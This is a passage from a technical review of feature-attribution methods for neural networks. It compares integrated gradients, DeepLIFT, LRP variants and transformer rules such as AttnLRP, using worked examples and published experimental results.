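Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The sums inside the outer ReLUs differ only when x1 is below 1, and then neither sum is positive, so both networks return zero. They therefore compute the same function. At (3, 1) the output is 1, and with a baseline of (0, 0) the scores are:

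| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, basic rule, bias included in the shares | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| LRP, basic rule, bias left out of the shares | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

In network A, the sum inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT uses a slope of ½ for both inputs. In network B, the sum starts at 0 and ends at 1, so DeepLIFT uses a slope of 1. Between those endpoints, the sum first falls to −1/3 while the inner ReLU is off, then climbs to 1, crossing zero halfway along the line. The outer ReLU is therefore on for only half of the line, as in network A, but DeepLIFT's slope doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the endpoints.

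Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also scores the two networks differently, but this is true only if LRP leaves the bias out of the shares. If it includes the bias, the basic rule equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, so the inputs must score (3, −1) in both networks. These scores sum to 2, and the bias receives the remaining −1. On this pair of networks, LRP is either invariant or complete for the inputs, depending on how it treats the bias.

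### Relevance for pixels that have no effect

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) describes a much more extreme case, a 2 × 2 grid of photographs in which each photograph has its own classifier with no connection to the other three. Any relevance that an attribution method assigns to those three for that classifier's output must be wrong.

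They then inserted a linear layer just below the first layer of one classifier. Most of its units pass on the original signals unchanged. Of the two additional units, one sums the signals from the three disconnected photographs, and the other computes the negative of that sum. Both feed the classifier with equal weights, so they cancel, and the network's output stays the same for every input.

Suppose a unit in the classifier receives 1 from its own photograph, 99 from the first additional unit and −99 from the second. Its total is still 1. But the z+ rule ignores the −99 and divides the relevance in proportion to 1 and 99, so 99% of it goes to photographs that can't affect the output. When Rao and colleagues made this change to VGG19, a standard image classifier, nearly all the relevance moved to the disconnected photographs. The z+ rule conserved relevance at every step, so checking for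 conservation would not have revealed the error.

The basic rule would avoid this error because it would assign 99 times the unit's relevance to one additional unit and −99 times to the other, and the two amounts would cancel at the layer below.

This shows what can happen, but it isn't evidence that trained networks contain such units. Before the change, LRP assigned almost all its relevance to the correct photograph. In a different test with ordinary grids, where the network could use all four photographs, the same version of LRP highlighted the right one better than the other methods did.

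A milder version of the problem comes up in practice. Many image networks use batch normalization layers, which shift and rescale the values of each unit. After training, a programmer can merge these layers into their neighbors without changing the output. Rao and colleagues chose to merge them, noting that LRP users can handle these layers in several ways and that equivalent versions of a network may get different relevance scores.

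### Explaining the computation itself

According to *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), a strength of its gradient method is that users don't need to know the network's implementation in detail. But Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have not addressed the logic a network uses.

The different scores for networks A and B are informative for a researcher who wants to understand that logic. In network B, one hidden unit adds 2 to the final sum and another subtracts 1, which matches DeepLIFT's scores of (2, −1). Network A has no hidden unit with the value 2 because it subtracts the 1 later. The two networks reach the same answer by different steps, so a method that describes those steps should give them different scores.

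This is a good reason to let scores depend on the internal computation, but it doesn't justify every local rule. In Rao and colleagues' modified network, an accurate description of the computation would include both added units and show that they cancel. The z+ rule counts only one of them, so it misdescribes the internal steps as well as the function.

Assigning scores to hidden units does not require a local rule either. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) writes the network as F(x) = G(H(x)), where H computes the hidden layer and G computes the output from it. Conductance depends on G and H but not on how the network implements them. It can therefore distinguish networks A and B by their hidden values, using only true derivatives.

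The best argument for a local rule here is an experiment by Shrikumar and colleagues, who compared conductance with DeepLIFT on a network that classifies handwritten digits. For each image, they took the 10% of units in a layer that differed most from their baseline values and reset them to baseline. They then compared the change in the output with the sum of those units' scores.

| Method | Average error, first convolutional layer | Average error, second convolutional layer | Running time |
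|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 458 | 256 | 564 seconds |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale throughout | 454 | 255 | 14 seconds |
| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel in the fully connected layers | 422 | 146 | 15 seconds |

DeepLIFT with RevealCancel predicted the changes best, even though it is not implementation invariant. DeepLIFT with Rescale throughout did about as well as conductance, so the choice of rule mattered. Shrikumar and colleagues say that better batching would speed up their conductance code, so part of the difference in running time comes from how the code was written. They still say that users who need implementation invariance may prefer conductance.

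### Layer-wise Integrated Gradients

In *LIG* (Layer-wise Integrated Gradients), Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) measured how well separately computed attributions combine inside the language model BERT-base. BERT-base is a 12-layer transformer that represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. Each layer has an attention part, in which 12 units called heads mix information between tokens, followed by an MLP part, which processes each token separately.

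For each token that a layer produces, they compared two ways of dividing credit among the tokens that went in:

1. Apply integrated gradients to the attention part, to get each input token's share of each head's output.
2. Apply integrated gradients to the MLP part, to get each head's share of the layer's output.
3. Multiply the two shares for each head, and add up the products over all 12 heads.
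4. Apply integrated gradients to the whole layer at once, and measure the distance between the two lists of shares.

Integrated gradients explains a single number, but each part of the layer returns a list of numbers. Suzuki and colleagues therefore explain the size of the list's change from its baseline value. They scale the scores so that each list of shares sums to 1, and they show that the combined list does too. As in the product example, two lists can both sum to 1 and still disagree, so Suzuki and colleagues measure the distance between them as the square root of the summed squared differences. Two lists that each give all the credit to one token are 1.41 apart if the tokens are different.

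They ran the comparison on 1,700 sentences and tried several baselines for each part. The smallest average distances were:

| Baseline for the whole layer | Smallest average distance |
|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.769 |
| The representation of the token being explained | 0.214 |
| The same, with an estimate added for that token's own share | 0.784 |

Suzuki and colleagues warn against ranking these three figures, because each baseline changes the list that serves as the reference. The figure that looks best, 0.214, leaves out each token's own share. Its baseline is the token's own representation, so the token doesn't change along the path and its share is zero in both lists.

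For a given whole-layer baseline, the attention part's baseline affected the distance most. Switching the MLP part's baseline between zeros and the value inherited from the attention part changed the distance by only about 0.001.

Bent paths probably explain only part of the distances. Each layer has a shortcut that carries a token's representation past the attention heads. The whole-layer calculation varies what enters the shortcut, but the combined calculation holds it fixed and so leaves out one route from the token to itself. This may account for much of the distance in the two rows that include the token's own share. Measuring only the size of each head's change also loses the direction of that change between the attention step and the MLP step. If a token shifts a head's output in a direction that matters to the MLP step but adds almost nothing to the size of the change, the token gets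 almost no credit through that head.

If the calculation included the shortcut and multiplied the derivatives at each point on the actual path, as conductance does, its result would match the whole-layer attribution exactly. It would also show how much of each token's attribution went through each head.

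## What studying each layer separately shows, and what it misses

Local rules work on one layer at a time, and for conservation, checking them one layer at a time is enough. Write a layer's rule as a matrix with one column for each upper unit, listing the fractions of that unit's relevance that go to each unit below. In the running example, h1 has relevance 3 and h2 has relevance 4, and the lower layer looks like this:

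| Rule | Column for h1 | Column for h2 | Column sums | Scores for (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (2, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 and 1 | (8, −1) |
| z+ | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 and 1 | (5, 2) |
| ε, with ε = 1 | (1, −0.5) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.5 and 0.8 | (4.6, 0.1) |

*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* calls a rule conserving if every column of its matrix sums to 1, so that each unit passes on exactly the score it received. Multiplying two such matrices gives another whose columns sum to 1, so conservation at every layer implies completeness at the input.

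The same sums also show where an error occurs. With ε = 1, the total first falls below 7 at the input, so the loss happens in the lower layer. The column sums show how much of it comes from each hidden unit. They are a stricter check than layer totals, which stay the same if one unit passes on too much and another too little by the same amount.

### Conservation leaves the scores open

When a column of n fractions must sum to 1, n − 1 of them can still be chosen freely. Suppose h1 passes a fraction p of its relevance to x1 and h2 passes a fraction q, with the rest going to x2. The score for x1 is then 3p + 4q, and x2 gets the rest of the 7. With q = ½, setting p = 2 gives the basic rule's scores, p = 1 gives those of the z+ rule, and p = 32⅔ gives (100, −93). Varying p can produce any pair of scores that sums to 7, so in this network conservation at every layer restricts the input scores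 no more than completeness at the input does.

Montavon and colleagues also require that scores never be negative, which keeps p and q between 0 and 1 and rules out the more extreme answers. But in a deep network, this requirement has a side effect that checking a single layer would not reveal.

### Why the later layers lose influence

A layer whose two columns are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) conserves relevance and has no negative entries. We can stack several copies of this layer and compare two explanations, one that starts with all the relevance on the first upper unit and one that starts with all of it on the second. If these were the output units for "cat" and "dog", the two explanations would be for different labels.

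| Layers passed | Starting from the first unit | Starting from the second unit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | 0.0024 |
| 10 | (0.5714, 0.4286) | (0.5714, 0.4286) | 0.000006 |

Each layer multiplies the difference between two relevance lists with the same total by 0.3. If the lists differ by (d, −d), the layer turns this difference into (0.7d − 0.4d, 0.3d − 0.6d), which is (0.3d, −0.3d). After ten layers, the explanations for "cat" and "dog" are the same to four decimal places.

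In the running example, the z+ matrix halves the gap, but the basic rule's matrix multiplies it by 1.5 because it has a negative entry, −1.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) proved a general version. Under certain conditions, the product of a long sequence of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of the same list of numbers c. The result at the bottom is then c times a single number, and only that number depends on the relevance that enters at the top. Software usually rescales attribution maps for display, which removes that number, except perhaps its sign.

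The proof tracks the largest angle between any two columns of the product. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces each column with a non-negative mixture of the old columns. These mixtures lie between the old columns, so the largest angle can't grow and must settle at some value. If that value were above zero, further multiplications would keep raising the cosine of the angle by at least a fixed factor. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the angle must go to zero.

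The layers nearest the input supply the columns, and each later layer only affects how they are mixed, within an ever narrower range. The last layers, which separate one label from another, have the least influence on the map.

The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit, and it excludes limits that have a column of zeros or two orthogonal columns. Non-negative columns are orthogonal when the two units pass relevance to entirely different units below, so their relevance does not mix. This exception matters in convolutional layers, where each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image and distant units share no inputs. Relevance then converges first within each location, and more slowly across the whole image.

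Sixt and colleagues also ran a simulation, because a theorem about infinitely many layers doesn't show what happens in a network with sixteen. They multiplied random non-negative matrices with the same dimensions as the layers in the image classifier VGG-16. After seven multiplications, the columns of the product were identical up to rounding error. Setting half the entries to zero slowed this convergence only slightly.

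### Tests on image classifiers

The theorem covers the z+ rule, and therefore Excitation Backprop and most of Deep Taylor Decomposition, which both use it. It doesn't cover the αβ rule with a negative β, PatternAttribution or Guided Backpropagation. For those methods, Sixt and colleagues relied on experiments with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images. In two of their three tests, they compared maps using SSIM, an image-similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images.

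| Test | What the researchers changed | Methods that converge | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random output | Explained a random label instead of the correct one | SSIM very close to 1 | SSIM between 0.4 and 0.8 |
| Parameter randomization | Replaced the weights with random ones, from the last layer down | SSIM close to 1, even with random convolutional layers | Maps changed |
| Cosine similarity convergence | Started two backward passes from different random relevance | Cosine similarity of at least 0.99 | No such convergence |

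Adebayo and colleagues introduced the parameter randomization test in 2018. Randomizing the weights changes the network's predictions, so a map that stays the same can't be explaining them. Randomizing the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of a z+ map, as the theorem allows, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the inverted map and reported the higher of the two similarities.

The third test measures convergence directly. If two random lists of relevance start out almost unrelated but point in the same direction by the time they reach the lower layers, the layers in between have erased the difference. The researchers used five random lists per image, for a total of 1,000 backward paths. Only basic LRP and DeepLIFT clearly avoided convergence. The αβ rule converged with the common setting α = 2 and β = −1. It converged less strongly on VGG-16 with α = 5 and β = −4, but the maps were also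 noisier. On the six-layer network, the median similarity for the z+ rule was already above 0.999999, so convergence doesn't require a very deep network.

In one example, the z+ rule produced two maps for a single image, one explaining the label "Persian cat" and the other "King Charles spaniel". After rescaling, the maps differed by only 0.000371 in L1 norm, the sum of the absolute differences.

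Using the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers helps in some networks. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights did change the resulting maps, but mainly by strengthening or weakening whole areas, while the fine detail within each area stayed the same. Sixt and Landgraf describe the effect as a coarse grid: if the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 locations, the layers above it can only rescale a fixed map in 64 places.

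On ResNet-50, the combination didn't prevent convergence across the whole image. This network averages over all locations just before its single fully connected layer, so every location receives the same starting signal. Its last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, which a few 3 × 3 filters almost cover.

Other researchers have tried to restore the differences between the maps for different labels by subtracting a map for all the other labels from the chosen label's map. Sixt and colleagues argue that this does not remove the convergence, since it only magnifies the small difference that remains.

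They suggest several reasons why so few people had noticed the failure. Nobody has a correct map to compare with, so it is easy to blame the network for a strange explanation. Standard image collections mostly show one kind of object per picture, which hides a failure to distinguish between objects. The failure may also do little harm in some uses. For example, local low-level features may be enough to show evidence of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan, because the disease affects the whole brain and the image contains little evidence against it.

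### Why DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT also separates positive and negative contributions, but in its weighted sums it lets them mix again. A lower unit whose value is above its baseline receives

R⁺ = (positive weights) · (positive relevance from above) + (negative weights) · (negative relevance from above)

A negative weight times a negative relevance is positive, so the two streams keep feeding into each other. The rule for units below their baseline works the same way.

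Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the second term, so that positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative weights. The altered method was among the fastest to converge. This is convincing evidence because they changed only one part of the method.

A map that is the same for every label can't explain why the network chose one label over another, but avoiding convergence doesn't make a method accurate. Sixt and colleagues cite an experiment that removed the highest-scored pixels from the images and retrained the network. Integrated gradients, which doesn't converge, did as badly as Guided Backpropagation, which does, and both did worse than random scores.

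### The dispute over the tests

Arras, Osman and Samek replied in 2022 with a test that used questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects, so they knew which objects each question concerned. According to Sixt and Landgraf, the z+ rule highlighted the right objects particularly well, and Arras and colleagues suggested that convergence might dominate only in networks with very many layers.

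Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network, reaching 93.47% accuracy against 93.3% in the original, and compared 1,000 maps. The map didn't visibly change when they explained a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", but it highlighted different objects when they changed the question.

They trace this to the network's design, which pairs up all 64 locations in its image features and attaches a representation of the question to every pair. The question therefore affects unit values below the final layers, and the z+ rule uses those values to divide relevance. The rule can find the objects the question is about without using the part of the network that picks the answer. This means a map can match the known objects but fail to explain the answer, so both sides' measurements can be right.

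According to Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, a paper by Binder and colleagues criticized randomization tests, finding that they rank methods differently from tests that delete pixels. The paper by Binder and colleagues also argued that randomizing a network from the top down tends to preserve the scale of the units' values, so units with large values keep making large contributions.

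The second objection has some merit. If only the top layers are random, the lower layers still detect the same edges in the same places, so some similarity between the maps is reasonable. But the objection doesn't apply to the random-output test, which leaves every weight unchanged and computes the map for a different label, or to the cosine test, which doesn't randomize weights either. So even without the randomization test, the case against using the z+ rule to explain one particular label is strong.

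Zheng and colleagues also tested whether large values were responsible. They started the backward pass from either the 10% of units in a layer with the largest values or the 10% with the smallest nonzero values. The two maps differed when the pass started in a low layer but not when it started in a high one, so large values can't be the whole explanation. For the z+ rule, the rank-one theorem predicts the same pattern, because the starting point stops affecting the map after enough layers.

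### Aligning with the input

Zheng and colleagues offer an explanation that also covers Guided Backpropagation, which lacks the linearity that the rank-one theorem requires. They observe that Guided Backpropagation, the z+ rule and a related method, RectGrad, all discard negative terms during the backward pass, and that this moves the result closer to the input.

Suppose a network has two inputs and eight hidden ReLU units, whose weight vectors have length 1 and point in eight evenly spaced directions. For the input (1, 0), only the units at 0°, 45° and −45° are active. If the output adds the first and third and subtracts the second, the true gradient is (1, −1.41), and the cosine of its angle to the input is 0.58. Guided Backpropagation drops the unit with the negative output weight and returns (1.71, −0.71), with a cosine of 0.92. Every active unit's weight vector points within 90° of the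 input, so adding these vectors without subtracting any gives a direction close to the input's.

Zheng and colleagues proved that in a network with one hidden layer, the result is approximately proportional to the input if there are enough hidden units and their weights are random and favor no direction. A second theorem, also for one hidden layer, shows that the result resembles the input more closely when the signal arriving from above already resembles the layer's own values than when that signal is unrelated. It assumes that the units' weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long, which is nearly true of random weights in large layers but less true of trained ones.

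They combine the two theorems into an account of deep networks in which alignment at each layer improves alignment at the next. They support that step more with experiments than with proof. As they replaced the true gradient rule with a modified one in more layers of VGG-16, from the top down, the final map grew steadily more similar to the input. The similarity was higher with random weights than with trained ones. Weights drawn evenly from a ring, which favor no direction, gave about as much alignment as the usual Gaussian weights. Drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which favors some directions over others, gave much less.

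They also claim an advantage over the rank-one theorem, which they read as predicting that no change to the top layers can affect the map. To test this, they deleted most of the weights instead of randomizing them, keeping only 0.25% of the input units in a linear layer and one row and column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much more of their content than after randomization.

This is weaker evidence against Sixt and colleagues than it looks. Their theorem excludes matrices whose columns don't overlap, and deleting most of a layer's connections brings it closer to that case. They also expected convergence in convolutional layers to be partly local, which lets the top layers determine how much relevance each area receives. The two accounts are compatible for the z+ rule, and the alignment account applies more broadly.

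Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show which input information a network uses, rather than scoring the inputs. With trained weights, for instance, the maps kept the edges of a bird but lost the leaves and branches behind it. That may be useful, but it isn't attribution in the sense of measuring how much each input contributes to one chosen output.

### Singular values and bounds on the scores

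Another way to study a layer is to compute the singular values of its matrix, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. A rank-one matrix has only one nonzero singular value, so a large ratio between the first and second suggests that the layer is erasing differences. Sixt and colleagues used this ratio for PatternAttribution, for which they couldn't prove convergence.

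But the ratios of individual layers don't determine the ratio for their product. Suppose one layer multiplies its first unit's relevance by 10 and its second unit's by 1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a ratio of 10, but together they multiply both units by 10, for a ratio of 1. For the ratios to compound, the directions that each layer stretches most have to line up. Sixt and colleagues therefore also examined the alignment between adjacent layers, and found that PatternAttribution's matrices lined up more than the network's plain weights did. They caution that this analysis used a single set of learned patterns.

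The same difficulty limits the singular-value analysis in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. For the z+ rule, the paper shows that no singular value of a layer with R output units exceeds √R, and it multiplies these limits to bound a whole network. For ten layers of 100 units, each layer contributes a factor of 10, so the bound is 10¹⁰ times the starting relevance. But z+ scores are never negative and never sum to more than the starting relevance, so no score can exceed it. The bound is far too high because it allows for the worst case in every layer at once, which can't happen.

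The paper acknowledges that this bound is too loose to be of much use, and derives a better one by tracking the sums of positive and negative relevance down through the layers. For the z+ rule, the range of possible scores equals the starting relevance at any depth. With α = 2 and β = −1, the new bound still grows quickly, reaching 786,432 times the starting relevance for ten layers. None of these bounds depends on the size of the network's weights, unlike the corresponding bound for the gradient.

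This keeps the scores from growing when the weights are large, and the paper presents it as the reason LRP reacts so little to randomized weights. That explanation seems incomplete, because limiting the size of the scores doesn't stop them from moving to different pixels, so their lack of movement still needs explaining.

Much of the apparent stability in the paper's experiments is a matter of scale. The experiments measure the distance between two average maps, each computed from a separate set of 25 to 100 altered copies of the same image. On ResNet-50, the typical distance was 447 to 1,796 times as large for the squared gradient as for the z+ rule. After rescaling the averages to the same length, it was only 2.1 to 3.1 times as large. With α = 2 and β = −1, it was 0.9 to 1.3 times as large, so the advantage nearly disappeared.

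The supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports pixel-deletion tests on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks. Results got worse when the αβ rule gave too much weight to negative contributions, although Sixt and colleagues regard negative relevance as crucial for avoiding convergence. Results also got worse when γ was too small, which brings the γ rule closer to the basic rule. Settings nearer to the z+ rule did better, even though that rule is the most prone to convergence.

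These findings don't have to conflict. On images with one main object, a map can do well on a deletion test just by locating that object, because deleting it lowers the score for its label whether or not the map would have been different for another label. The random-output test checks whether the map is specific to the label.

### Root points that justify anything

Deep Taylor Decomposition expands one layer at a time to avoid the difficulties of expanding the whole network. But Sixt and Landgraf proved that this doesn't enlarge the region where root points can lie. A hidden layer's root point and actual values must lie in the same linear region of all the layers above it.

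In practice, root points often fall outside the input's linear region. Sixt and Landgraf tested this on a small random network with three layers, ten inputs and ten units per hidden layer. For the γ rule with γ = 1, only 38.70% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, though the theory requires all of them to. The network also gave exactly the same output for 13.85% of the root points as for the input, so the step from those points to the input explains none of the output.

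The true share of valid points may be lower than 38.70%, because two separate regions can have the same gradient. The network was untrained, so the percentages are weak evidence about real classifiers. But Sixt and Landgraf needed only one counterexample to show that the rules don't guarantee valid root points. They expect worse results for deeper networks, because these can have many more regions.

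The running example shows how root points that move with the input can justify any scores at all. The relevance of h1 is 3 · (h1 − r1), where r1 is the root point. Let r1 be 0 at the current input, but let it change at a rate k1 as h1 changes. The relevance of h1 is still 3, but its slope is now 3 · (1 − k1). If the root point for h2 changes at a rate k2, the slope there is 1 − k2. The next expansion uses these slopes, and with a root point of zero for the inputs it gives

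x1: 6 · (1 − k1) + 2 · (1 − k2)

x2: −3 · (1 − k1) + 2 · (1 − k2)

Fixed root points have k1 = k2 = 0 and give the familiar scores (8, −1). Setting k1 = 16/9 and k2 = −4/3 gives (0, 7), which is complete but assigns the entire output to the second input, even though removing that input would raise the output. Choosing other rates can produce any other pair of scores.

This result shows that deriving a rule from Deep Taylor Decomposition is no evidence that the rule is right, because one could derive a bad rule in the same way. It doesn't show that the z+ rule is wrong, because nobody uses such root points and the standard rules avoid the problem by treating the factor passed down from above as a constant. Sixt and Landgraf point out that Deep Taylor Decomposition has no result comparable to the one for Shapley values, which are the only scores that satisfy a short list of stated requirements.

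Smooth nonlinearities would remove the borders between regions, but each expansion requires differentiating the one before it, so a network with n layers produces derivatives of order n. Sixt and Landgraf say it is unclear how these derivatives behave.

### What the Taylor-interaction framework covers

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) compares methods by how they divide a Taylor expansion of the output around a baseline. Terms with one input are independent effects, and terms with several are interactions. For example, with a zero baseline, F = x1 + x1 · x2² at the input (2, 1) has an independent effect of 2 for x1 and an interaction of 2 between x1 and x2.

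| Method | How it divides the interaction | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Equally | (3, 1) | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | In proportion to the exponents, 1 to 2 | (2.67, 1.33) | 4 |
| Deleting one input at a time | All of it to each input | (4, 2) | 6 |

They propose that a faithful method should include almost all of the expansion, divide each effect only among the inputs involved in it, and make those shares add up to exactly the whole effect. Deleting one input at a time fails the last requirement because it counts the interaction twice. By their analysis, Shapley values, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale meet all three.

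This conclusion covers much less for DeepLIFT than for Shapley values and integrated gradients, whose theorems apply to the whole function from input to output. Deng and colleagues treat one unit as the output and the layer directly below it as the input when they analyze the αβ rule, Deep Taylor Decomposition, both DeepLIFT rules and Deep SHAP, which combines Shapley values layer by layer. The ε rule is the only propagated method with a theorem for the whole network, because it reduces to gradient times input when the nonlinearities are ReLUs.

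Their experiments have the same gap. The researchers compared the formulas with actual scores for seven methods, on a polynomial and a small sigmoid network, and found average errors of at most 2.69%, but they left out the propagated methods because the formulas for those mainly describe what happens between adjacent layers.

Studying a single layer reveals a real fault in the z+ and αβ rules. Suppose two inputs both lower a unit's value and interact with each other, while a third raises it. The rules assign part of the interaction between the first two inputs to the third, which wasn't involved in it. A network can consist of a single layer, so one layer is enough to show that a rule can go wrong.

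DeepLIFT with Rescale and integrated gradients have the same formula in the framework, but they are not the same method. Their scores differ on network B from the previous section, which has one ReLU layer inside another.

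## Transformers, where the local rule changes the answer

In a ReLU network, the ε rule gives the same scores as gradient times input, so choosing the rule adds nothing to the gradient. In a transformer the two can differ a great deal, because of four operations:

- Attention lets each token collect information from other tokens by taking a weighted average of lists of numbers called values, one list per token.
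- Softmax produces the weights for that average, by turning attention scores (how well one token's "query" matches another token's "key") into positive numbers that sum to 1.
- Normalization divides the numbers that represent a token by a measure of their overall size.
- Gating multiplies one signal by another, which controls how much of the first gets through.

### Why gradient times input stops adding up

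By Euler's theorem, gradient times input sums to zero for any function whose output stays the same when all its inputs are scaled by the same factor. Normalization is such a function, because doubling the values in a token's vector also doubles the divisor.

Llama models use root-mean-square normalization. For the pair (3, 4), the root mean square is √((9 + 16)/2) = 3.54, so the first output is 3/3.54 = 0.849. The gradient of that output is (0.181, −0.136), and gradient times input gives (0.543, −0.543), which sums to zero. The gradient correctly reflects that scaling both inputs together has no effect, but the scores don't account for the output's value of 0.849.

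GPT-2 and Llama models normalize just before the final weighted sums that score each possible next word. If we multiply the value of each unit below this normalization by its derivative, the products already sum to about zero. GPT-2's version, layer normalization, also subtracts the mean. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) cites a calculation by Ali and colleagues for a typical case, in which the inputs together receive about one-millionth of the output.

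Integrated gradients doesn't fix this without a lot of computation. Suppose the baseline is zero and the formula adds 10⁻⁶ under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. The exact scores for (3, 4) are then (5.12, −4.27). They sum to 0.849, but almost the whole rise in the output happens very close to zero. An approximation that uses the midpoints of 50 equal steps misses this rise and returns (3.19, −3.19), so the scores again sum to zero.

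The usual remedy is to treat the divisor as a constant in the backward pass. The scores become (0.849, 0), which are complete, but the zero does not reflect the second input's effect on the first output. Raising that input from 4 to 5 would lower the first output to 0.728.

Products cause the opposite problem, because gradient times input counts them twice. For 2 · 3 = 6, it gives 6 to each factor. Mehri and colleagues proved that this always happens when both factors have complete scores, with bias scores included. For a quotient of two such functions, the scores always sum to zero.

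| Operation | Output | Gradient times input | Sum | Scores under a modified rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization of (3, 4), first output | 0.849 | (0.543, −0.543) | 0 | (0.849, 0), with a constant divisor |
| Product 2 · 3 | 6 | (6, 6) | 12 | (3, 3), with half to each factor |
| Gate SiLU(2) · 3 | 5.28 | (6.54, 5.28) | 11.83 | (2.64, 2.64), with LRP's factor for SiLU and half to each |
| Softmax of (2, 1), first weight | 0.731 | (0.393, −0.197) | 0.197 | AttnLRP keeps the gradient's scores and assigns 0.534 to a bias |

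### The rules of Ali and colleagues and of AttnLRP

Ali and colleagues adapted LRP to transformers in 2022 by treating the divisor in normalization and the attention weights as constants. Attention then becomes an ordinary weighted sum of the values, so all the relevance goes to the values and none to the queries and keys. Later papers call this version CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

AttnLRP, the method that Achtibat and colleagues introduced, keeps the rule for normalization, which they derive from Deep Taylor Decomposition with a root point of zero. It differs in how it treats attention:

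| Operation | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Constant divisor | Constant divisor |
| Attention weights times values | Everything to the values | Half to the weights, half to the values |
| Softmax | Receives no relevance | Gradient times input, with the rest assigned to a bias |
| Queries times keys | Receive no relevance | Half to each |

The half rule agrees with Shapley values for a zero baseline, because a product is zero until both factors are switched on.

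The two groups disagree about the softmax. Ali and colleagues argued that a decomposition of a nonlinear function should assign none of its output to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues accept this for normalization and products, which return zero when their inputs are zero. But a softmax over N attention scores returns 1/N for each token even when every score is zero, and they see no reason to attribute that 1/N to the scores.

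For example, if a token attends to two tokens with attention scores of 2 and 1 and values of 10 and 0, the weights are 0.731 and 0.269, so the output is 7.31.

| Method | First value | First attention score | Second attention score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 7.31 | 3.93 | −1.97 | 9.28 |
| CP-LRP | 7.31 | 0 | 0 | 7.31 |
| AttnLRP | 3.66 | 1.97 | −0.98 | 4.64 |

CP-LRP is complete here but assigns no relevance for directing attention to the first token. AttnLRP does, and the missing 2.67 goes to the bias.

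In this example, AttnLRP's scores are exactly half the gradient-times-input scores, so the ranking is the same. The ranking can change in a full transformer, because AttnLRP halves a route's weight each time the route passes through attention, but not when it takes the shortcut around attention. A route through the values of ten attention layers therefore gets 1/1,024 of its weight in the true gradient. CP-LRP keeps that route at full weight but removes every route through the queries and keys.

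Completeness doesn't determine which treatment is better. Mehri and colleagues proved that if both factors of a product have complete scores, multiplying their gradients by any two numbers that sum to 1 keeps the result complete. An even split uses ½ and ½, and treating one factor as a constant uses 0 and 1. Their method, LibraGrad, splits gated layers evenly but treats attention weights as constants, because the softmax doesn't have complete scores.

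### Tests that delete parts of the input

Achtibat and colleagues used the same faithfulness measure as the DynamicLRP study, the area between two deletion curves. Higher is better, and random scores get about zero. They tested the image classifier ViT-B-16 and the language model LLaMa 2-7b.

| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMa 2-7b, next word on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
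| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention weighted by its gradient | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with the γ rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP did best on all three tasks, and gradient times input was close to random on the language model. On images, however, most of the gain came from the γ rule, which is used in the linear layers and is unrelated to attention. It raised CP-LRP from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP, which also uses it, added only 0.13. The γ rule suppresses noise that Achtibat and colleagues saw in vision transformers but not in language models.

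Mehri and colleagues tested LibraGrad on ViT-B with 1,000 images from each of four datasets, deleting the highest-scored parts of each image first. Their measure is higher when the classifier's accuracy falls further, and random scores gave 26.9.

| Method | With true gradients | With LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 37.0 | 38.1 |
| GenAtt (attention weighted by its gradient) | 53.4 | 55.2 |
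| FullGrad+ (adds up scores from every layer, including biases) | 48.1 | 62.8 |

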